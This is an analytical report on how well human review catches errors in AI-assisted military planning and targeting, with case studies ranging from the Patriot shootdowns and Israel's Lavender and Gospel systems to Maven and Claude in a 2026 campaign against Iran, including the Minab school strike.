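The reason for the cadets' advantage is also uncertain. They had more experience with AI than the public group, took the test in 2025 rather than 2022 and were all in the United States. They also did much better during practice, although the adjusted comparison accounts for that. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped, but they say their study can't prove it.

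Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of the time) as when they were told it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The public group hardly reacted. The researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other one. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' reaction as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it would be one only if the description were true. Human review therefore depends partly on safety assurance. Officers who believe that a model has passed thorough tests will probably defer to it more, which is dangerous if the program waived those tests.

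Better models may also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A better model can still be worth having. If its error rate fell from 10 percent to 1 percent and reviewers caught 50 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, five wrong recommendations in 1,000 would get through instead of 20. But anyone who assumed that reviewers still caught 80 percent would expect only two.

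People can also trust a machine too little. By Kahn and colleagues' count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure may overstate distrust, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people whose first answer already matched the advice. But rejecting correct advice can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

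Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The adviser in their experiment, which was not a language model, gave one of two answers that participants could compare with a picture. A language model can write a page of reasons, and CSET warns that these models can state false information confidently, invent justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. However, a model that links each claim to its source could make checking quicker. Until someone tests intelligence staff on language model output, the 8 percent figure is a weak basis for estimating how often they would approve mistakes in it.

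### Battle plans written by machines

The US Air Force has compared AI planning tools with its own staff in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers build tools for a particular planning task, and military staff work on simulated problems with and without them. According to the Air Force, the tools in the first experiment, in 2025, made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

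In DASH-2, held that summer, the task was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. But he added that not all of the software's plans would work, and that the errors in them were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. To catch that mistake, a reviewer has to know how the weapon finds its target and what the weather will be.

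The Department of Defense's release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive. It reported that the software was as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. Software has an advantage here because developers can fix a fault once for every user, while each new group of staff can repeat a human error.

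The volume of output makes human review difficult, though. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, around 90 of each 300 would be unworkable. Even at one second each, checking all 6,000 would take 100 minutes. Staff would look at only the few options the software ranked highest, and would never learn whether a lower-ranked one was better.

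The DASH-3 experiment, in September 2025, produced the best result for the AI tools. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems that included planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account by Henley, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce plans, and that the Air Force judged 48 percent of these viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid. Organizers watched for hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output, and saw none.

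If those rates held in real operations, commanders would have a strong reason to let software write the first draft, because refusing would mean knowingly accepting many more bad plans. The humans' poor score also weakens the assumption that an unaided staff is the safe option.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot details that the software retained. The company with the winning tool had also cleaned the data and adjusted the spreadsheets so its software could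 read them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The comparison is also uneven, because 97 percent was the best tool's score and 48 percent described human performance in general. A fairer comparison would include the best human team or the average tool. Nobody flew the missions, so "viable" means evaluators thought a plan would work. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of combat have ever been adequately validated unless they were based on physics, so there is no easy way to check the evaluators' judgment.

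DASH-3 also can't show that the developers had fixed the weather problem from DASH-2, because a tool could score 97 percent in its simulation and still choose infrared weapons on a cloudy day. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so organizers introduced events such as closed airfields by hand.

In a war, staff would have to catch the remaining 3 percent while working under pressure, like the people in the experiment. About half of the plans those people wrote themselves failed. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, but the Air Force's published figures don't include how many faulty machine plans the participants caught. That number would be more useful for judging the human check than the software's speed.

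Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, was skeptical at first but came to find the tools useful. Nguyen called some of the tools' plans "about 80% solutions" that gave staff a foundation to build on, and said this increased trust in the system. Treating a plan as a draft is sensible. The risk comes later, when staff have seen many good drafts and have less time to finish the remaining 20 percent themselves.

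Results from 2026 have added little on accuracy. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends from an experiment in May showed much faster decisions, but that analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a sprint with more realistic scenarios, including rules of engagement that changed during the exercise, but doesn't report what share of the plans were workable.

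### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air and missile defense system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and fires interceptors. It can run in a semi-automatic or an automatic mode. Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to get right.

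During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, reports that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Caplin (2004), the junior defense minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said the battery was following its rules for self-defense when it fired.

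The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats more than on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognizing false alarms.

The person who decided to fire also had almost no independent information to compare with the classification on the screen. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably lost power, although it appeared to the aircrew to be working. The battery was operating on its own, without its full communications equipment.

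In a second case, Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also found that the military's main electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had atrophied.

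Patriot nevertheless did its assigned job very well. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The Board also accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic design. If crews had stopped to investigate every real missile, people on the ground might have died.

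In Iraq, by contrast, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. If Patriot had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 4,500 sorties, it would have produced about as many false targets as real ones. Crews who fired whenever it identified a missile would then have been wrong about half the time, even though it classified almost every aircraft correctly.

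Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot engagements, which matches two out of 11. The 18 percent is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a recommendation to fire. Similarly, a targeting assistant that searches a city for a few dozen militants could misidentify only a tiny fraction of civilians and still be wrong in a large share of its recommendations, because nearly everyone it examines is a civilian.

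In the Tornado case, Patriot's software identified a target and a person approved the attack, which is how a targeting assistant and an officer would divide the work. A vendor could object that Patriot is a weapon, while the assistant only produces text. That difference matters for weapons rules, but it doesn't change how the work is divided. An officer reviewing an artillery target list will often have more time than the Patriot crew did, so the comparison is strongest when a headquarters uses the extra time to process more targets.

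The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This helps only when the machine shows them something to question. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The Register (2004) quotes a congressional watchdog's finding that a software fault had made the system's tracking less accurate the longer it ran, and it had been running for more than 100 hours. A crew could not have prevented this by rejecting a recommendation, because the system made none. Similarly, if a language model's summary leaves out a report that a family has moved into a house, the reviewer sees nothing that looks wrong.

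### When human review counts as a safeguard

The time available per decision is the easiest condition to check. At the Army's target pace, a 20-person cell would have 72 seconds per decision, about as long as the crew that shot down the Tornado had. Reported review times in Gaza and the tempo of the 2026 Iran campaign make this a current concern. A program should work out how long it takes to open the original reports and compare them with the recommendation, then limit recommendations to the number its staff can review at that speed.

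Extra minutes help little without independent sources. Reviewers should have access to the original intelligence and, for a lethal decision, at least one source that the model didn't use. They could also record their own judgment before seeing the model's ranking, as the cadets did. Both steps would take staff time and reduce the gain from automation. A headquarters could reserve them for nominations that might lead to someone's death and let staff check supply forecasts less thoroughly.

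Training has to give staff practice with the machine's mistakes, including those involving outdated addresses, similar names and plausible but unsupported reasons. It should mix these with correct recommendations so that staff also learn when to accept advice. A general course on how AI works is a poor substitute, because a reviewer can understand neural networks and still not know that a weapon's sensor can't see through cloud.

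Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a target, or to delay while they seek more information. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organization rather than an individual's bias. An officer who must justify every refusal but no approvals has a reason to approve. The procedure should require evidence for approvals and refusals alike, and a target should stay unapproved if the reviewer runs out of time.

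A program can test all of this by planting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how many reviewers approve. If the model is wrong 10 percent of the time and the commander will accept one bad approval in 1,000 recommendations, reviewers can miss no more than 1 percent of the errors. As with tests of the model itself, showing this takes about 300 planted errors with no misses. The program would need to repeat the test when it changes the model, because a new version may make different mistakes. The department's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models would leave little time to do so.

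## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers had to check software recommendations during the war in Gaza, and some have told journalists how they did it. The war began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on October 7, 2023. By mid-December, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, and the military said it was using AI to select many of them, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

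Most of the reporting concerns three systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures to attack. NZ Herald describes it as machine-learning software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks. Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. Where's Daddy? is meant to detect when a person marked as a target is in a particular place, so that the military can attack them there (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

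The three systems find patterns in data and produce locations, scores and alerts. None is a language model, so their record is poor evidence of how often a language model would misread a report. They are relevant because the Israeli military has defended them as tools for analysts, much as vendors now defend language models.

### Two accounts of the human check

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published its fullest defense of these systems in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. The IDF calls Gospel and Lavender "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference intelligence they already have. Under its rules, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Analysts may not rely solely on a suggestion from Gospel or on a person's presence in Lavender.

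Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported a very different practice. Six anonymous intelligence officers who had used the software while serving in the war said that, about two weeks into it, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without asking why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, they said, the remaining check on identity was to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

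The table compares the main claims with the military's position.

| Reported claim | Who made it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four anonymous officers | Denies that a kill list exists and calls Lavender a database |
| About 10 percent of the people it marked were not militants | Anonymous officers, citing an internal check | Gives no error rate, but says the tools reduce errors |
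| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | One anonymous officer, "B." | Says an analyst must independently examine every target |
| Officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two anonymous officers | Says it assesses the expected harm of each strike separately |
| Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked person came home | Anonymous officers | Does not mention the system in its statement |

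Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts. But the two sides do not contradict each other on every point, because the military mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. The military could require an independent examination and officers could still spend only 20 seconds on it if nobody enforced a minimum time.

In April 2024 the military said that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" (The Washington Times, 2024). This denial is harder to accept than its others, because Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data science and AI center in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The commander said "we rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people make the final decisions.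 A recorded lecture by a serving commander is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview, but it supports only the claim that such a system exists, not claims about how long anyone spent reviewing the results.

### What the reported error rate covers

The 10 percent figure comes from a manual check of a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. If the rate held for all 37,000, the software would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That isn't an estimate of deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list and the list's length kept changing.

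A random sample is a sensible first test of such a system. With 300 names, sampling error alone would leave the true rate between about 7 and 13 percent, which is at or near the limit of the loosest band on the safety scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce. A bigger problem is that officers reportedly changed the system's settings afterwards, and a test at one threshold is weak evidence about a lower one. B. said that when officers ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores, and that Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defense workers under broader definitions of a Hamas operative.

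The sample also tested only whether a person was affiliated with Hamas. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had passed to a son, a brother or another man. Listening for a male voice would not catch these errors, though it would catch a phone passed to a wife.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli military's reserves, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike. A team of 20 working eight hours each would spend 160 hours on one strike. The older process covered much more than the target's identity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the drop in effort per target is still very large. Mimran also warned that relying too much on AI could harden people's existing biases,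 and that some people might not go against the machine for fear of being wrong.

B., one of the officers who defended Lavender, trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grief and anger can distort judgment. To know whether Lavender was more accurate than analysts working without it, commanders would need those analysts' error rate, which nobody has published. Even if Lavender was more accurate, a proper review could have removed some of its errors. By the officers' account, the army instead treated the 90 percent accuracy figure as a reason to stop looking for them.

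The officers said the army preferred to strike suspected militants at home, often at night with their families present, and used unguided bombs on junior ones to save expensive weapons. Under those policies, many relatives would still have died even if the system had identified every militant correctly.

### Commercial models that transcribe and translate

Language models contributed to targeting through transcription and translation. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and made heavy use of transcription and translation tools. In March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology was nearly 200 times its level before the October 7 attack. These findings rest on internal company data, so they are better supported than the accounts of particular errors, most of which came from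 anonymous officers. The data did not show which OpenAI models the military used.

By an intelligence officer's account, the military gathers phone calls, texts and audio messages through mass surveillance, then transcribes and translates them on Azure. Officers search the text for terms and patterns, such as one person giving another directions, and can then cross-check what they find against the military's own targeting systems.

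An intelligence officer who led a project to build a language model for the military said in a 2024 lecture that existing models could process standard Arabic but not spoken dialects. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 was training a large model on intercepted conversations, though it was unclear whether anyone had started using it. The unit already had smaller language models that turned spoken Arabic into Hebrew text. Commanders in the West Bank could read this material and choose people to arrest without knowing Arabic or asking the unit's language centers for help, so a commander who did neither had no way of noticing a bad translation.

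Transcription can introduce errors before translation begins. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech, can add text that no one said, including violent rhetoric. The Associated Press did not establish that the Israeli military used Whisper, but an invented threat would be especially dangerous in software used to search phone calls for militants.

### From a phone call to a target file

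The most detailed example in the Associated Press investigation involves an Arabic word that can mean "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. In one case the software chose the wrong meaning, and the person verifying the translation initially missed the mistake. An intelligence officer who happened to be there caught it, and said it could have put people talking about payments on target lists. The Associated Press does not identify the model that made the error.

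If nobody had caught the mistranslation, the Hebrew text would have shown a man asking a relative about part of a weapon, when he had asked about a payment. An officer searching for weapons terms would have found the call, and a cross-check could have connected it to the man's profile. An analyst who opened the profile would have seen the time of the call and the names and numbers of the people on it, but would have had to take an extra step to read the translated transcript or listen to the audio. The transcript would have repeated the mistake in fluent Hebrew, so only someone who checked the original Arabic could have discovered it. Everyone who later approved the target would have relied on the same false evidence.

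An analyst may use the translations this software produces to decide who is a militant. The US services' safety guide recommends asking for the worst credible consequence of an error, and for a wrong translation, that is someone's death. Yet translation is clerical work, and a headquarters could easily buy the software as an office service. It sounds even more harmless than a decision-support system because it doesn't rank targets or recommend strikes.

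The error could also have affected many calls, because software that misreads a word in one call may misread it in every similar call. Far more people talk about payments than about grenade launchers, so most of the people a search found would have been harmless. A human interpreter can also confuse the two meanings, but a team of interpreters is less likely to do so every time.

The same officer described a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic that was the only incriminating evidence in several people's profiles. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 high school students. The officer caught this mistake too. It may not have involved translation, but it shows how little evidence a profile could contain.

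Both cases were near misses. The officer also reported seeing targeting mistakes that relied on incorrect machine translations, but the investigation does not say how many there were or whether anyone died. The Israeli military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. In the payment case, someone did check, but the check failed at first. One failure can't establish how often reviewers miss such errors, but it gives the military a good reason to test them by planting mistranslations in its files.

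### Microsoft's reviews

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence to date that the Israeli military had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza. The company confirmed that it supplied language translation, and acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers. Its reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, which could reveal a contract for a targeting system but would be very unlikely to reveal a mistranslated word in a target file.

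Microsoft opened a second review that August, after The Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft did this because of the mass surveillance and made no finding about targeting. An Israeli security official said the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the work to its other Azure subscriptions.

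Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* repeats the factual findings from September and still lists translation among the services the company provides to Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, and better guidance and reporting channels for employees. These steps may help it turn down bad contracts, but they do not include testing whether its translation is accurate enough for a particular military use.

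Neither Microsoft nor its outside lawyers looked at the ministry's content, because the company treats it as private. This is a reasonable rule for a cloud provider, but it means the company cannot say how well its translation works on intercepted calls. Only the military can measure that, and it declined to answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about commercial AI. In April 2024, UN special rapporteurs condemned the use of Gospel and Lavender, according to the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024), but they had not inspected the software.

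### The same label with different safeguards

The officers said that Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until the army approved its lists for general use. If they are right, the human check changed greatly within about two weeks while the official description stayed the same. MIL-STD-882E does not bind Israel, but under its scale, category 3 might be justified if an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each examined the evidence independently. A single 20-second check would put the same software in category 2, which requires more analysis and testing. The phrase "tool for analysts" fits both arrangements, so nobody can infer from it which one a military is using.

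Israel's military leaders also debated whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to a Jerusalem Post summary of a Washington Post investigation. But an analyst at RUSI, a British defense think tank, pointed out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims about these systems unless the military gives them access.

A November 2023 strike in Lebanon that killed three girls and their grandmother in a car shows how hard it is for outsiders to assign blame. One Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, and that the error could have happened at any point before or after that. A second source confirmed that the strike was a mistake. The military denied using AI during the strike itself but refused to say whether AI had helped select the target.

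The public evidence therefore can't show whether these systems made more mistakes than analysts would have without them, or whether a faulty translation has killed anyone. The military could narrow the dispute by publishing how many suggestions its analysts rejected and how long they spent on each.

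## Maven and Claude in the 2026 Iran campaign

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a joint air and missile campaign against Iran, which the US military named Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a product of the data company Palantir. By then Maven gave users access to Anthropic's language model Claude, so the campaign matches the earlier example of a targeting assistant more closely than the war in Gaza does.

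### From data to a strike order

Maven starts by collecting data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that such a system takes in information including sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, weather, the location and readiness of friendly units, and social media feeds. The software links related entries in one shared store, which it updates in near real time.

It then nominates targets by generating information suited to each user's job. An officer who plans artillery and missile attacks might see likely threats ranked by priority. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets.

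The next step pairs each target with a weapon. Maven can suggest which friendly units are best able to attack, and the officials told Klare that it helped choose the weapons used in Iran. A person then approves or rejects the strike, and after an approval the software can send the order to the unit. Central Command has not published who gave these approvals, or in what order.

Users can also redesign the workflow themselves. One headquarters might have a lawyer and a collateral-damage analyst review a target one after the other, while another has them review it at the same time. Testing Maven at the first headquarters would therefore give weak evidence about how well the second catches mistakes.

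### What Claude did inside Maven

Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That could mean Claude ranked the targets, summarized reports, turned a planner's typed question into a database search, or drafted the reasons for nominating a target. A summary that leaves out a school can do as much harm as a bad ranking.

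The public also doesn't know what instructions Claude received, which documents it could access or how often officers rejected its output. A safety engineer would need the first two facts to assign a software control category, and the third to check whether the category was right.

Published accuracy figures for Maven are for its image recognition. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are a good reason to keep analysts involved, but they predate the campaign and don't measure Claude's work.

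### A thousand targets in a day

Kane and Chaudhry write that the opening day's pace was more than double that of the first phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. They also cite a book, *Project Maven*, as reporting that the pace rose further, to 5,000 targets in a single day.

The table shows how much time these rates would leave for each decision if approvals continued around the clock. An approval line here means one person or group handling one target at a time.

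| Pace | One line | Ten lines | Fifty lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 5,000 targets in 24 hours | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |

The real number of lines is not public, so nobody outside the military can say which column is closest. The calculation assumes that officers approved each day's targets on that day. But planners had picked at least some of the opening targets before the war began, and may have had longer to examine them. Later strikes could also have hit the same target more than once, which would have needed less new review.

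A fast campaign can still allow careful review. Spending 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 21 reviewers working at a time could finish in 24 hours. Covering three shifts would take 63 people. Central Command could probably have found that many if it had made review a priority, although adding a lawyer and a damage analyst for each reviewer would triple the number.

Some targets can't wait for a long review. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes, and air defenses that survive the first day can kill aircrews on the second. But a building that has been in a database for years will still be there tomorrow. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) relays an Axios report that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces in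 late November. A few more hours checking fixed sites would have mattered little in a war of that length.

### Two accounts of human control

Cooper gave the official position in a statement on March 11: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He added that AI tools can do in seconds work that once took hours or even days. The statement addresses the fear that software fires weapons by itself, but it doesn't show that human decision-makers catch errors, because it gives no evidence that they notice bad recommendations.

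Critics responded most fully in July with the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project that follows AI through the steps of the targeting cycle, made with Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. In a Democracy Now! interview about the project, also titled *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf described military AI as a series of different algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws.

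Suppose a vision model, a translation model and a ranking model are each right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. An analyst who checks the image before it reaches the next model would raise that figure. Khlaaf's point therefore supports testing the whole chain, including the people in it, as well as each model.

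Khlaaf also said that fast targeting with AI that is 30 to 60 percent accurate is little different from indiscriminate attack. Khlaaf didn't specify which task that range applied to, and accuracy varies too much between tasks to assume it applies to target nomination.

In a separate statement for AI Now, Khlaaf argued that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support. This follows only if human reviewers catch almost none of the models' errors. A model that is wrong in one case in ten would be intolerable if it fired by itself, but might be acceptable if reviewers caught 99 percent of its errors. Khlaaf expects reviewers under time pressure to approve what the software recommends. The department could respond by publishing tests of how well its reviewers catch errors at the speed of a real campaign.

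Witnesses raised the same concern at a hearing in Washington on September 16. They told Congress that AI recommendations shorten the time a person has to intervene, Oliverio reported, and critics said the problem isn't limited to weapons that choose and attack targets themselves. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing intelligence is "exceedingly small". He added that one design flaw can have outsized effects because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence. None of these critics had Central Command's review times, which are not public.

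### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to at least 175, with children making up most of the dead. O'Connor gives a figure of 156 civilians killed, including 120 children.

Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry indicated that a US missile had hit an Iranian school. The Washington Post (2026) reported on March 11 that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported the next day that the US had opened a formal investigation.

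Bloomberg, which interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, gives the most detailed account of the cause. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes its findings. US databases listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. But walls and separate entrances appear to have divided the school from the neighboring base by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings.

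One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The notes never reached the people who planned the strike. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

Planners fed the outdated record into Maven along with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials said the pace of the opening attack left less time for further confirmation. The Department of Defense had cut its civilian harm reduction teams by roughly 90 percent in recent years, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on any of these teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

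That one remaining person could not have seriously checked the whole list. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day, without sleeping, would have left 86 seconds for each. The original ten people, splitting the list and also working without sleep, would have had about 14 minutes per target, which might have been enough to look up an address on a public map.

As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the school strike. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had put off for months a standard intelligence review that would help explain the error. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Associated Press (2026) cited a US official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that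 a strike had hit the school site. In October, DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that officials would withhold the findings until after the November elections.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* that the mission also described other US attacks as indiscriminate. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in March that Iran had hit the school.

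### Whether AI played a part

Two early accounts blamed people rather than AI for the school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) placed the strike alongside earlier US mistakes in Afghanistan. The 2015 hospital strike in Kunduz killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike on misidentified people killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US military was therefore capable of this kind of mistake before it used Claude.

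The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg named three failures: over-reliance on Maven, bad intelligence and outdated satellite images. Some users at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old records and contradictions in the intelligence, though it was unclear why.

The March and September accounts are compatible. People kept the outdated record and people approved the strike, but some of them may have checked less carefully because they thought the software had already checked. This would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

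No public evidence shows that Claude nominated, ranked or described the school, or that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data.

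Palantir said that finding outdated records was not its job, which may be correct under its contract. But some users thought the software performed this safety function, and the government's staff did not perform it for this site. A program can call its software decision support without settling who checks for outdated records.

Reliance on AI reportedly contributed to the strike, but an error by AI remains unproven. The claim about reliance rests on anonymous officials describing an unpublished review. The full report could strengthen or weaken that claim, especially if investigators kept the logs of what Maven displayed and what users asked.

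### What testing could have caught

Evaluating Claude by itself would probably not have saved the school. A language model could pass every test of translation, summary and reasoning and still accurately repeat a record that wrongly listed a site as a military facility. Tests for refusals and alignment would have been even less useful.

A hazard analysis of the whole targeting process would have had a much better chance of finding these problems. Engineers would have asked what happens if a record is out of date, seen that it could lead to a strike on civilians, and looked for safeguards. They would have found a database that didn't receive analysts' notes from another system. They could also have interviewed users and learned that some relied on a warning the software didn't provide.

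A simple exercise could have shown the same thing before the war. Testers could have added 20 former military sites to a practice list, including a barracks that is now a clinic, and made recent images available. If Maven had flagged none of them and staff had approved 15, the exercise would have shown that neither the software nor the reviewers reliably caught outdated records.

The department could also have audited the data. Checking 300 randomly chosen sites for half an hour each would take 150 staff hours. Even if all 300 records were current, close to 1 percent of the rest could still be outdated. On a list of 1,000 targets, that could mean about ten outdated records, so the department would still need to check each target that might contain civilians.

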